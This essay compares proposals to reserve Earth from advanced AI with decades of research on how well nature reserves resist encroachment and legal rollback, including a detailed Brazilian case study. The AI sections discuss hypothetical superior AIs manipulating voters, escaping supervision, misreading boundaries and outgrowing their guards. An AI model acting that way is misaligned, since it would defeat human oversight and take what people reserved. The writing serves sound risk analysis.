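# Reserving a region from advanced AI: the evidence from protected areas

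## Protected areas and the proposals to reserve a region from advanced AI

A protected area is a bounded piece of land or sea where law or custom limits human use to conserve nature. In Yosemite National Park in California, for example, people may hike but may not open a mine. Governments have created protected areas since the nineteenth century, and ecologists and economists have spent decades measuring what happens inside and outside them. Several writers on artificial intelligence propose that very capable machines should leave some region alone, usually Earth, while they use everything else. Nobody has tried this, but the research on protected areas is relevant because they are the best-studied case of land that powerful users must stay off.

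This section uses the same terms for protected areas and for regions reserved from AI. A reserved zone is any region that a capable agent should leave alone: a nature reserve, a planet, or a people's territory such as North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where India forbids outsiders to land. The intruder is the party that the rule excludes, the guard is the party that keeps it out, and the prize is whatever the intruder wants inside the zone. In an elephant park, these are the poacher, the ranger and the ivory. A superior optimizer is an agent that pursues its goals far more effectively than those who guard or live in the zone. Humans are superior optimizers relative to mountain gorillas, and an AI that could out-plan every government would be one relative to humans. A superior optimizer need not be malicious, just as most people who have harmed gorillas had nothing against them.

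### Protected land and sea today

Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* (2026) gives the official count, drawn from a database that governments, landowners and others update monthly. In August 2026 the database held 296,001 protected areas covering 17.36 per cent of the world's land and inland waters, and 16,942 covering 9.81 per cent of the sea. It also lists "other effective area-based conservation measures", places that conserve nature without the legal status of a reserve. Including them raises coverage to 18.45 per cent of land and inland waters and 10.03 per cent of the sea.

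In 2022 governments set a goal of protecting 30 per cent of land and 30 per cent of ocean by 2030, known as Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. The target also calls for reserves to be effective, connected to one another and respectful of the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities (Protected Planet, 2024). According to Together for the Ocean's *protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within reach* (2026), existing government commitments would protect about 27 per cent of land and 12 per cent of ocean by the deadline. Land may already be closer to the goal than the official count suggests. Cornwall (2026), in *We’re way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, described a study that found millions of acres of overlooked conservation land, including sacred sites and watershed reserves, and Neves (2026), in *Mundo está mais perto da meta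 de proteger 30% das terras*, gave an estimate of 26.8 per cent. Both reports cautioned that much of this land is not where conservation is most needed.

All these percentages count the area designated as protected, however well it is managed. Klimmek (2026) found that in January 2026 only 6.7 per cent of protected and conserved areas had at least one assessment of their management in the global database. The rest may be well managed, but there are no assessments in the database to confirm it. Mongabay (2026) reported that 10 per cent of the ocean was designated as protected in March 2026, but only about 3.3 per cent had full or high protection from extraction and other destructive activities.

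### The proposals

The oldest of the proposals is *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), by a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. It describes a future in the middle of the twenty-first century in which fully automated companies do all the work and ordinary people live on the taxes those companies pay. Earth is reserved for biological humans. People who convert themselves into something much more powerful must leave, along with any superintelligence that grows out of them. Anyone may convert, but those who do give up their legal standing as human beings, and with it the vote, the tax-funded income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they receive a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space, and complete freedom once there.

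Moravec gave more thought to how the region would be protected than most of his successors did. In his proposal, human voters set the taxes and the laws, and robots cannot vote. The designers of each company build the law into its motives, much like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, so that it has no motive to cheat. If a company occasionally breaks the law anyway, "police clauses" make the law-abiding companies suppress it together, by refusing it services or by force. Antitrust rules split any company that grows too large. The police clauses could also extend to defending the planet against threats from space.

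Under this plan, many superhuman machines guard Earth, and humans control the machines. Moravec himself gave reasons to worry about that control. He expected the companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws, which people would then have to tune. He also expected them to model human psychology so well that they could nudge their customers, who are also the voters, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The emigrants may also grow without limit while the companies defending Earth from them spend their effort on inventing consumer goods, so it is hard to see why the companies would keep up.

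Later writers described a larger reserve and said less about how it would be protected. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide readership, considered an AI that keeps the Milky Way for humans and the rest of Earth's life but turns almost all the rest of the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. This summary comes from *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), which mentions no separate guard for the reserve; the AI that optimizes the other galaxies spares this one because its makers asked it to.

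Baum and Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, developed the idea into a proposal with several parts, and the journal *Futures* published a version in April 2026. They begin by imagining a genie that will grant humanity one wish and can do anything physics allows, but cannot do its own moral reasoning, so people have to tell it what to aim for. If they ask for as much moral value as possible, the genie may find a more valuable use for the atoms in human bodies. This raises the question of whether humans should accept being replaced by something better in every morally relevant way. One intuition is that they should, because more value is better and favouring one's own species is a prejudice. Another is that the death of everyone alive would be a catastrophe whatever came after.

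The Earth-Cosmos Binary gives each intuition its own territory. Humans and other Earth-life keep Earth and some of the space around it. The genie, or the AI it stands for, performs "radical optimization" on the rest, rearranging matter to maximize some chosen criterion, for example by turning a planet into a giant mind. Baum and Owe defend this structure but leave open where the boundary runs, what criterion applies beyond it, and what happens inside it.

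The main argument for these proposals is that they offer a compromise. People who want to preserve Earth-life give up very little that it has ever used, since only five probes from Earth have gone beyond the Solar System. People who want to optimize give up one star out of at least a hundred billion in our galaxy, which is itself one of at least a hundred billion galaxies, though whether an AI would care how small this sacrifice is remains a separate question. Factions that might otherwise go to war over what the technology is for, possibly with nuclear weapons, could both agree to such an arrangement. It also hedges against error. If people told an AI to maximize happiness and it filled the cosmos with smiley faces, Earth would survive even though the rest of the cosmos would be worthless.

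Baum and Owe concede in a footnote that the hedge works only when the AI optimizes the wrong thing. If the boundary fails, the value on Earth could be lost too. This caveat deserves more than a footnote because the two failures are unlikely to be independent. The same AI interprets both the goal and the boundary, and there is no special reason to expect one that misunderstands "happiness" badly enough to make smiley faces to understand "Earth and its vicinity" correctly. Baum and Owe also expect the AI to start optimizing just outside the boundary, where the nearest permitted matter lies.

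They already make the comparison with parks in their paper. They trace the idea to "planetary parks", regions that Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck suggested leaving in their original state when people settle the rest of a planet. They also propose "exopreserves", modeled on national parks, around any other inhabited or specially valuable worlds.

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, proposes nearly the same arrangement because of a worry about bias. It argues that if AI safety succeeds, humans will choose whether to fill the universe with people much like those alive now or with something stranger, such as digital minds. The stranger future might be thousands or millions of times better, if a digital life is worth as much as a biological one and needs far fewer resources. But people who expect to die in that future will not judge it fairly, and the post compares them to someone reasoning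 at gunpoint. It therefore proposes that humanity first promise to reserve Earth or the Solar System for humans only, forever, so that people can think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives.

The wall would shut out everything that isn't human, and the post names nobody to guard it. This omission matters more here than it does for Baum and Owe, because the sanctuary's benefit depends on people being confident, when they make their decision, that it will last. If they have reason to think the wall will fail, whether in a few centuries or a few weeks, they are still deciding under threat.

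The newest and most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario thinks should happen. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. By 2036 the world has three kinds of territory. Industrial special economic zones hold strip mines and city-sized robot factories with no people in them. "Arcologies" are huge towers for living and shopping, surrounded by nature. Historic and nature preserves cover everything else, 99 per cent of the world, and in them Yosemite, Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025. People may live in the preserves and visit them, but the robot economy, most of which is on its way to space, must stay out.

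At first, states guard the preserves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the United States, China and other countries confine AI-driven growth to the special zones, which they all monitor. This reverses the usual layout of a park, because the boundary encloses the industry instead of the protected land. The AIs themselves run in heavily guarded data centres, and for most of the 2030s they stay at about the level of the best human minds. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned (that they want what humans want them to want), humans hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government, including the final say over nuclear weapons, and keep ordinary policy for themselves. Alexander acknowledges that the earlier controls would not hold a true superintelligence. The handover therefore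 happens at about the time when AIs become too capable for humans to guard against, and from then on the preserves depend on the AIs' good intentions.

### The objection to 99 per cent

The scenario's short passage on land drew a reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*. The post points out that reserves now cover about 18 per cent of land and the world is struggling to reach 30, yet the scenario passes triple that target in a decade without explaining how. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scenario's 99 per cent includes whole cities. The post considers two ways such an expansion could happen.

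People might leave the reserved region because the jobs and comforts are in the arcologies. Without them, roofs would fall in and paths would wash out. Animal populations also need people to monitor and manage them, work that today often depends on small budgets and volunteers. The result would be a mass rewilding, which may or may not be worth having, but it would not preserve a city like Paris as it was in 2025.

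Planning which places to preserve would mean deciding whose neighbourhood becomes a warehouse and what to do about residents who refuse to move. According to the post, this job is about as large as Plan A itself, and no existing organization could take it on. Leaving it to the market would probably preserve the richest districts and their version of history. The post argues that AI is unlikely to fill the gap either, because much of the knowledge of how to look after a particular place has not been digitized, and the communities that hold it often resist outsiders. The scenario also doesn't adequately justify spending materials and machines on old buildings and footpaths while the robot economy is still short of both.

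Commenters on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* dispute its facts about land. One notes that most of the land people use is farmed, and that farms could move into multi-storey buildings if electricity and labour were cheap. The same commenter would have "more AI" manage the preserves, and argues that if AI can't do that job yet, the takeover of land by industry is probably not urgent yet either. The commenter also doubts that early superintelligence would need even 1 per cent of the planet's surface, and guesses at ten to ten thousand times less, which is between the area of Spain and that of a large city. Another commenter observes that inhabited regions already behave like preserves because zoning rules limit development. The post's author finds this awkward for the scenario, which relies on strong property rights to protect people but puts its arcologies where planning law can't apply.

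"More AI" is a fair answer to the question of labour, and possibly of money, but it does not address consent. It would also give AI the job of running a preserve meant to keep AI at a distance. The commenter who estimated land use expects that land will not be scarce, at least until humans no longer make the decisions if the AI refuses. That condition deserved more attention, because a reserved zone has to survive beyond that point and the estimate does not cover what happens then.

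### With and without an instruction

These proposals mix two situations. In one, the makers of an AI have told it to stay out of the zone and have succeeded in making it care about the order. Examples are Baum and Owe's genie, Bostrom's galaxy-sparing AI, Moravec's law-abiding companies and the aligned AIs of Plan A after 2040. Such an AI doesn't need a barrier to keep it out. But the zone can still be harmed if the AI misreads the order, or if the people with authority over it change the order. The AI may also stay outside the zone but ruin it by heating or shading it. Even if it obeys perfectly, another AI with different makers may not.

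In the other situation, the AI has no such instruction, or has one that it doesn't care about. Moravec's emigrants are in this situation because their bargain frees them from further interference from home. Moravec described another example to the journalist Charles Platt in a 1995 interview for *Wired*. A company puts its robot research division in space and then goes bankrupt. With nobody supervising them, the machines become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that turns all the nearby material into more machines. This example is useful because it shows how machines that start out under orders could end up without any just because a business fails.

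Only a few things could keep an AI of this kind out of a zone. A guard might be strong enough to stop it, or to deter it by making the expected penalty larger than the gain. Max Tegmark, a physicist, has imagined property rights that machines respect in this role. The zone might contain nothing worth taking. Or the AI might have what some writers call pseudokindness, a very small but real weight on what weaker beings want. Pseudokindness could make Earth a reserved zone without anyone having asked for one, since, according to a comment under *Sanctuary for Humans*, a pseudokind AI that is otherwise badly aligned would let humanity live and keep the future for itself.

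The evidence from parks does not apply equally to the two situations. A poacher knows the rule but doesn't share its purpose, much like the AI that has no instruction it cares about. An AI that wants the zone intact is more like the park service. Park services also lose ground, but to pollution that drifts in and legislatures that redraw park boundaries, rather than to their own poaching.

### The argument from erosion

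Put as an argument, the analogy between nature reserves and a zone reserved from AI runs like this:

1. Nature reserves erode, and they do so by known mechanisms: encroachment (unlawful use that usually grows by small steps), weak enforcement, damage that starts outside the boundary, and legal rollback, in which the authorities lawfully loosen the rules, shrink the reserve or abolish it.
2. These mechanisms come from the incentives of the intruder and not from peculiarities of human beings.
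3. A superior optimizer would have the same incentives towards a zone reserved from it.
4. So zones reserved from a superior optimizer would erode too.

Premise 1 is a question for fieldwork. Plenty of reserves are in good condition, but some of them sit on rock, ice or steep slopes that nobody wanted, and would look the same without a boundary. Whether a park is healthy or damaged therefore doesn't by itself show whether its boundary had any effect.

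The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Bribes, poverty and four-year election cycles all appear in the history of reserves, and all seem distinctly human. But any agent that wants timber, human or not, has a reason to cut a valuable stand beside a new road. Damage from outside a reserve fits the premise least well. When fertilizer from a farm washes into a wetland, the farm's owner isn't trying to exploit the wetland and just doesn't have to pay for the damage. Premise 2 covers such cases only if "incentives" includes the lack of any reason to be careful.

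Premise 3 is false of an AI that truly wants the zone left alone. For any other AI, whether the premise holds depends on what lies inside the zone, what the AI could get more easily elsewhere, and whether it cares about the inhabitants. The argument also assumes, without stating it as a premise, that the guard does not grow stronger along with the intruder. Moravec's police clauses and Plan A's aligned AIs are both attempts to make that assumption false. Even if every step holds, the argument does not establish how quickly the zone would erode. Parks tend to erode over decades, at the pace of road building, logging and legislation, and a superior optimizer need not be that slow.

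## Do boundaries protect, or do reserves sit where nobody wants the land?

Egmont National Park in New Zealand covers a volcano, and much of the forest left in that part of the country grows on its slopes. The trees stop close to the park boundary, where the ground also gets steeper. The boundary looks very effective, but farmers might have left the mountain alone even without it.

The counterfactual impact of a reserve is the difference between what happened in it and what would have happened there without protection. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it. A reserve can lose a tenth of its forest and still have a large impact if it would otherwise have lost half. A reserve can also be intact and have no impact, if nobody would have disturbed the land anyway.

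Residual siting means placing reserves on land that few people want, so that they survive without much protection. Devillers, Pressey and colleagues warn in *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* that new marine reserves may follow the pattern of reserves on land and end up in remote waters with little to extract. They see a strong political motive for this, since residual reserves cost little and cause few conflicts with the people who use the sea.

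### Where governments put reserves

Conservationists have long suspected that parks mostly protect "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, checked this in the 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of reserves. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and modelled how likely each square was to lie in a reserve, based on its elevation, slope, distance to roads and cities, suitability for farming and the number of species in its region. If governments chose land typical of their countries, none of these facts would improve the prediction.

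In most countries, the land's characteristics helped predict whether it was protected. Distance to roads was a significant predictor in 134 countries, and in 108 of those, reserves tended to be farther from roads. The results for slope and distance to cities were similar. The tendency for reserves to be on high ground was weaker, and there was no reliable pattern across countries for farm suitability. In the median country, the probability of protection predicted from these characteristics alone was three times as high for protected land as for unprotected land.

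The bias was stronger for the strictest reserves. The International Union for Conservation of Nature sorts reserves into six categories, and Joppa and Pfaff found that the first two, which allow the least human use, were on higher, steeper and more remote land than the rest. The strictest rules therefore tend to apply where there is the least human use to prevent. Exceptions include the National Wildlife Refuge System in the United States, which targets breeding birds and occupies fairly low and fertile land.

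### Matching, step by step

Comparing land inside a reserve with land outside it mixes up the effects of the rule and the terrain. Researchers usually separate the two by matching. In this invented example, a reserve holds 100 forested plots, most of them steep and remote, while most of the 1,000 unprotected plots around it are flat and close to a road. Over twenty years, people clear some plots in both groups.

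| Type of plot | Plots in reserve | Cleared in reserve | Plots outside | Cleared outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and remote | 80 | 2 | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Flat, near a road | 20 | 4 | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 6 (6%) | 1,000 | 330 (33%) |

In the raw comparison, 33 per cent of plots were lost outside the reserve and 6 per cent inside, so the reserve seems to have saved 27 plots in every hundred.

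To match plots, a researcher first lists the characteristics that affect both where governments put reserves and where people clear forest, which here are slope and road access, then pairs each plot in the reserve with a similar unprotected plot. The 80 steep plots get 80 steep partners, of which 5 per cent, or 4 plots, lost their forest. The 20 flat plots get 20 flat partners, of which 40 per cent, or 8 plots, lost theirs. The matched group therefore lost 12 plots out of 100. After checking that the two groups are alike in slope and access, the researcher subtracts the reserve's loss of 6 plots from those 12, which leaves an impact of 6 points. The other 21 points came from the terrain.

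The reserve is still worth having, since it halved the loss. But four of the six plots it saved were on flat land, which makes up only a fifth of its area. On the steep land, 78 of the 80 plots survived, and 76 would have survived without the reserve.

Real studies match thousands of plots on many characteristics, often by combining them into an estimated probability that a plot would be in a reserve. The method's main weakness is that it can't account for characteristics the researcher did not measure. If planners knew that a reserved valley had poor soil but the database doesn't record it, the unprotected plot matched with that valley may be better farmland, which would make the estimated impact too high. Neighbouring plots also tend to lose their forest together, so they aren't independent evidence. In *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design*, Negret, Di Marco and colleagues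 (2020) found that the estimated effect of Colombia's reserves shrank as their models took better account of this. In *Methodology to identify ecologically matching areas and its applications in conservation planning*, Milanesi, Chiarucci and colleagues (2026) add that matching plot by plot can produce a scattered set of plots that doesn't resemble any real park. They propose looking for whole areas of the same size and shape as the park instead.

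### What remains after matching

*Global protected area impacts* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2010) applied matching to the same 147 countries. In a worldwide sample, 94 per cent of protected land had natural cover in 2000, against 78 per cent of unprotected land. Matching cut that gap from 16 points to 4. Comparing reserves only with land less than 10 kilometres away did not remove the location bias, because that land differed too much in slope, access and other characteristics. After matching, protection still showed some benefit in three quarters of the countries, and the benefit was larger on flat land and near cities.

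Costa Rica gave a similar result. *Measuring the effectiveness of protected-area networks in reducing deforestation* (Andam, Ferraro and colleagues, 2008) used matching to study the country's forests between 1960 and 1997. It estimated that about 10 per cent of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection, and that methods which ignored location overstated the amount of forest saved by more than 65 per cent. *Protected Areas' Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation* (Pfaff, Robalino and colleagues, 2015) found that correcting for location roughly halved the estimated impact, and that reserves near roads and cities had more impact than remote ones. *Causal inference in conservation policy* (2026), an evaluation of the Peruvian Amazon, reports that reserves reduced forest loss in the long run, but that the very large ones, such as Manu, had no significant effect. This is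 probably because they were under less pressure to begin with.

The correction can also be very small, or go the other way. Between 2000 and 2015 Colombia's reserves lost 1.54 per cent of their forest, while unprotected land lost 2.72 per cent and matched unprotected land lost 2.61 per cent, so terrain explained very little of the gap. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* (Graham, Geldmann and colleagues, 2021) covers 692 reserves, which lost 3.19 per cent of their forest cover from 2000 to 2018. Unprotected land lost 9.73 per cent and matched unprotected land lost 10.27 per cent, so matching made protection look slightly better.

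Results within Southeast Asia differ widely from the regional average. In Indonesia matching reduced the estimated saving from 11.84 points to 3.93, while in Vietnam it raised the saving from 7.56 points to 10.27. In the Philippines the reserves lost about three times as much forest as matched land. Graham and colleagues suggest that the differences depend on how much forest a country has left. Loggers and farmers can go to unprotected land where forest is plentiful, but where little is left they have few other places to go and the pressure falls on the reserves. If that is right, a reserve can stop being residual just because the alternatives have run out.

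### How well protection works

The most discouraging global result comes from *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (2019), which looked beyond forests. Geldmann, Manica and colleagues combined population density, night-time lights and cropland into an index of human pressure, then compared its change between 1995 and 2010 in 12,315 reserves in 152 countries with its change on matched land. On average, the reserves had not slowed the growth of pressure. They did better than matched land in North America, Australasia and the region covering Europe and northern Asia, but worse in the tropics. Farming was the biggest problem. In sub-Saharan Africa, cropland grew almost twice as fast inside reserves as on matched land.

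One possible reason a reserve could do worse than no reserve, according to Geldmann and colleagues, is that declaring it can weaken the rights of the people who already live there and used to keep outsiders away. The state may then provide too few rangers to replace them. Planners may also have known about threats missing from the data and placed reserves where they expected those threats, which would make the comparison unfair to the reserves. Reserves that were remote and under little pressure in 1995 did worst relative to their matches, so remoteness doesn't guarantee protection once people start to arrive.

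The same researchers found a better result for forest reserves in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, where pressure had grown less inside the reserves than on matched land. *Effectiveness of protected areas in conserving tropical forest birds* (Cazalis, Princé and colleagues, 2020) used birdwatchers' records from eight regions of tropical forest. Deforestation in the reserves was on average 46.7 per cent lower than on comparable unprotected land. The reserves didn't consistently have more bird species overall, but they had 17.8 per cent more species that depend on forest and 19 per cent more that are threatened or nearly so. In other words, protection kept common birds from replacing rarer ones. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* (2026) found that strict reserves there reduced forest loss by a quarter.

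Some of the most useful evidence comes from land that many people want, such as the core of the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna. Farms, pasture and towns already cover about two thirds of it. Paiva, Brites and Machado (2015), in *The Role of Protected Areas in the Avoidance of Anthropogenic Conversion*, matched reserves there with similar unprotected land. They found that most of the reserves helped keep natural habitat, though by widely varying amounts, which can't easily be explained by siting reserves on unwanted land.

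Protecting a habitat doesn't always help the species in it. *Mixed effects of a national protected area network* (Santangeli, Weigel and colleagues, 2023) compared trends for 638 species on matched sites in Finland over four decades and found that protection made no detectable difference to most of them. Among birds, 19 per cent of species did better in reserves and 12 per cent did worse. When the analysis included only the years after each site gained protection, the share doing better rose to 25 per cent and the negative effects disappeared. Where protection helped, it usually slowed a decline and very rarely reversed one.

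Timothy Neal, an economist at the University of New South Wales, used regression discontinuity instead of matching. This method compares forest just inside a boundary with forest just outside it, where the terrain should be nearly the same. Down To Earth's *Study shows protected areas only 30% effective in combating deforestation* reports his results for more than 300,000 reserves from 2000 to 2022. The reserves slowed deforestation by about 30 per cent on average, and the effect was 56 per cent in Malaysia, 11 per cent in Indonesia and close to zero in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A comparison at the boundary gives little evidence about the deep interior of a large park, where there may have been no threat to stop.

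*Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness* (Papunen, Maeda and Eklund, 2026), the broadest recent account, reviews 189 articles. Most found that reserves help, though many effects were small or statistically insignificant and some reserves failed outright. The review cites a global estimate that about 71 per cent of reserves prevent some forest loss, but that only 30 per cent of the total loss is avoided. Li (2024), with data on more than 160,000 reserves, found a 33 per cent reduction in habitat loss. These estimates of the effect and Neal's measure slightly different things, but all are roughly a third.

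The figure of a third may be too high for reserves in general. Papunen and colleagues found that 69 per cent of studies covered only forest reserves and 3 per cent covered only other ecosystems, and Geldmann's results suggest that grassland does worse. Few of the studies tested how sensitive their results were to their assumptions.

Part of the disagreement over whether protection works comes from whether its effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. *The Environmental Impacts of Protected Area Policy* (Reynaert, Souza-Rodrigues and Van Benthem) concludes that in most cases protection has had at most a modest effect on forest cover, with stronger effects where there is pressure to develop. Where little forest is being cleared, protection can save only a little, even if it stops all clearing. In Colombia the matched difference was only about 1 percentage point of forest over fifteen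 years, but that was a 40 per cent reduction in the rate of loss.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when use moves from a reserve to other land, usually nearby. *What is a unit of nature?*, a paper on biodiversity credits, distinguishes direct leakage from market leakage. In direct leakage, a farmer who stops using one field clears another. In market leakage, a smaller harvest raises prices, which encourages other people to clear land elsewhere. Direct leakage is difficult to measure, and market leakage is harder because the new field may be on another continent.

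Leakage reduces a reserve's real benefit and can also inflate the estimate of it. In the invented example, the reserve prevented six clearings. If three of them moved to the matched plots outside, there would be 15 clearings there instead of 12, and the estimated impact would rise from 6 points to 9. The true saving across the whole landscape would fall to 3, so the estimate would be three times the true figure. The estimate can also be too low if rangers discourage logging just beyond the boundary, because the matched plots there would then have fewer clearings than they would have had without the reserve.

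Researchers check for leakage, where protection pushes clearing onto nearby land, by measuring what happens in the zones around a reserve. *Impact of protected areas on deforestation in Madagascar from 2000 to 2023* (2026) describes a plan to do this. The results so far differ by place. Andam and colleagues found negligible leakage in Costa Rica. Papunen and colleagues cite one study that detected leakage across a sample of 120 reserves on three continents, and another that found protection in Cambodia benefited the land nearby.

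### Would Earth be residual land?

Manu has kept its forest, but that is weak evidence of whether its boundary would protect the forest if a highway reached it. Similarly, an AI's years of staying out of a reserved zone are informative only if it was able to enter and had something to gain by entering. If it had no use for the zone, its staying out is like the survival of the 76 steep plots that nobody would have cleared anyway.

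No one can match Earth with a similar inhabited planet that has no boundary. Any argument about whether Earth would be residual land to a superior AI has to rest on what the AI would want and what it could get elsewhere.

On the scale of the Solar System, Earth looks residual, since it has about a fifth of one per cent of the planets' mass and intercepts a minute share of the Sun's light. Baum and Owe's compromise relies on this smallness. Their reasoning is close to the political motive that Devillers and colleagues describe at sea, where the easiest reserve to agree on is the one that restricts other users least. This is a poor way for a park service to achieve impact, but people on Earth would need to survive, whether or not the boundary was the reason. They would be safer in a zone that the intruder doesn't want than in one that a guard has to defend.

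However, mass is a poor measure of demand. Reserves tend to lie far from roads and cities, whereas Earth has the chip factories, power stations and data centres an AI would depend on, and the mines and ports that supply them. The metal in an asteroid is no use until somebody builds the rockets and machines to fetch it, and at first those have to come from Earth. A superior optimizer in a hurry would therefore have good reason to start with the matter closest to its existing equipment. In this respect Earth resembles flat land beside a road, and human reserves on land that people wanted have only partly held, even with guards about as capable as the intruders.

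I think the second case is stronger for the early years and the first for later ones.

Earth could be highly sought after at first and become residual later, once factories in space can supply themselves. Parks usually go through this in the opposite order. A remote park has few visitors until a road arrives decades later, which gives its guards some time to prepare. Earth would have to get through the period of greatest demand first. After that, its safety would depend on whether matter that is easier to obtain remained available elsewhere, much as the safety of a forest reserve seems to depend on how much other forest is left.

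## Encroachment and enforcement

Encroachment is unlawful use of a reserve that usually grows in small steps, such as a track, then a clearing beside it, then a hut and a fence. Encroachers stay, unlike raiders, so each step begins where the last one ended. A poacher who shoots an elephant and goes home does serious harm, but the herd can recover if such raids are rare enough. Encroachment also differs from legal rollback, in which the authorities change the rule and nobody has to break it. Encroachers often hope for a rollback, though, because it would let them keep what they took.

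### Thirty years in Jaci-Paraná

The state of Rondônia, in the Brazilian Amazon, created the Jaci-Paraná Extractive Reserve in 1996. An extractive reserve is a protected area for people who live off the standing forest. Mongabay's *Brazil judge fines slaughterhouses for Amazon deforestation* reports that this one covers 197,000 hectares, about a quarter more than Greater London, and that only local rubber tappers may live there, gathering latex and fruit. Leôncio and Costa's *Entre a proteção ambiental e o retrocesso legislativo* reports that people had cleared little of it by 2000. By 2024 almost 80 per cent of the forest was gone, mostly replaced by cattle pasture, and ABC News' *Judge in Brazil orders slaughterhouses to pay for Amazon reforestation* ranked it the most ravaged reserve in the Brazilian Amazon.

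Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported that ranchers, loggers and land-grabbers opened roads, took out timber and burned the forest, both to expand their ranches and to frighten the residents. Roads make every later step easier because trucks can carry timber out and cattle in. According to The Independent's *Brazilian state's deforestation amnesty poses 'one of the greatest threats'*, land-grabbers usually turn cleared forest into pasture to show economic activity, hoping that a government will one day legalize their claim.

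The rubber tappers left under threat. ((o))eco's *Sai extrativista, entra boi* describes a visit with Laudicéia Soares, the daughter and granddaughter of rubber tappers, to her overgrown wooden house. The house had been empty since seven armed men threatened her father, her husband and two cousins. By then, about half the forest was gone and more than 100,000 cattle grazed in the reserve. Driving out families like hers also removed the people most likely to notice newcomers and object to them.

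All of this was known. Imazon, a research institute that tracks clearing in the Amazon, listed Jaci-Paraná among the region's ten most deforested reserves for 2012 to 2015. Amnesty International found that the state's animal health agency had issued transport permits for cattle entering the reserve, where commercial ranching is illegal. The same agency counted the cattle there, so the state had little trouble detecting them. The agency's figure for September 2023 was 216,047 animals, according to Araujo's doctoral thesis on the reserve.

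While the ranchers were moving in, politicians kept trying to change the law. In 2011 the state removed part of the reserve to make room for the lake behind the Santo Antônio dam, according to a judgment of the state's high court, the Tribunal de Justiça de Rondônia. In 2014 the state assembly abolished the reserve and three others. The high court reversed this about two years later, ((o))eco reported in *Justiça suspende revogação de Unidades de Conservação em Rondônia*.

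The largest cut came in May 2021, when a law proposed by the governor reduced the reserve by 88.5 per cent, from about 191,000 hectares to 22,000, according to *Razões de amicus curiae*. Ecoporé, SOS Amazônia, WWF-Brasil and other groups, including an Indigenous organization, filed this court brief. The government's leader in the assembly defended the law as help for farmers with calloused hands. Paulo Bonavigo, who had coordinated the state's reserves from 2011 to 2013, told IHU (2021) that small farmers were a minority there. On his visits, local people would point out which properties belonged to a senator, a deputy and the mayor. He said many owners used front men, which made it hard to prove who held the land.

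The state's attorney general argued that the cut was unconstitutional, according to the case file at the Tribunal de Justiça de Rondônia, and the court annulled it in November 2021. The Climate Litigation Database records that appeals failed. The same law had also taken about 50,000 hectares from the neighbouring Guajará-Mirim State Park, and Mongabay's *Slashing of forest protections ignites land grabbing frenzy in Brazilian Amazon* (2021) reported that people kept invading the park even after the annulment.

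By the time the 2021 law passed, prosecutors had brought 98 lawsuits against the ranchers and won almost $30 million in reparations, but hardly anyone obeyed the rulings, according to the Pulitzer Center. In September 2024 a judge ordered two slaughterhouses and three ranchers to pay 4.2 million reais, about $762,000, in the first ruling against companies that bought the cattle. The state estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion. Much of the evidence came from transfer papers on which the ranchers themselves had named the reserve as the animals' origin, evidently not expecting anyone to use the papers against them. According to Business Moment (2025), people cleared another 880 hectares of the reserve that year, out of 962 hectares lost across 42 reserves near the BR-319 highway.

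The Assembleia Legislativa de Rondônia took a different approach in its *Lei Complementar nº 1.274, de 28 de abril de 2025* (2025), which keeps the reserve but legalizes the ranchers inside it. Anyone whose occupation appears in a government register by 28 April 2025 can apply to stay for 30 years. They don't get title to the land, and they must submit plans to restore damaged areas and promise not to expand. In return, the law annuls all their fines and ends the civil suits against them, the companies that bought from them, the state and its officials. It justifies this partly by citing the official permits that let the ranchers' goods circulate, which Amnesty International criticized for enabling illegal ranching.

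State prosecutors challenged the amnesty in court on 13 May 2025, and opponents also petitioned the Supreme Court within days. That September, the state signed an agreement to carry out a Supreme Court order for more enforcement money and promised to clear occupiers from a different reserve by December, Rondônia Dinâmica (2025) reported. A year later, the families still living in Jaci-Paraná faced death threats, gunfire and expulsion, and federal prosecutors asked a judge for urgent measures to protect them, according to Combate Racismo Ambiental's *Resex Jaci-Paraná (RO)* (2026).

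### Why no single step provoked a response

Prosecutors identified 778 invaders in Jaci-Paraná. If they were responsible for all the clearing, and had spread it evenly over the years from 1996 to 2024, each would have cleared about 7 hectares a year, less than 0.005 per cent of the reserve. The actual clearing was far more uneven, but the average gives an idea of how small a single offence is compared with the whole reserve.

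Responding to an offence is expensive. In an invented example, one new clearing does 10 units of damage, and sending a team to remove the settler costs 50. A guard who compares the two will leave the settler alone. Some years later there are a hundred clearings, and the damage has reached 1,000. But removing the settlers would now cost 5,000, because they have houses, herds, children at school and a representative in the assembly. The guard again does nothing. The damage never exceeded the cost of undoing it, yet spending 50 to remove the first settler would have been worthwhile if it had deterred the other ninety-nine.

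Acting early is the far-sighted choice, but guards often wait because they cannot tell which of many small clearings will grow. The agency also pays for the operation this year, while the benefit comes much later, perhaps to someone else. And with a fixed number of staff, sending a team to remove one settler leaves some other place unwatched.

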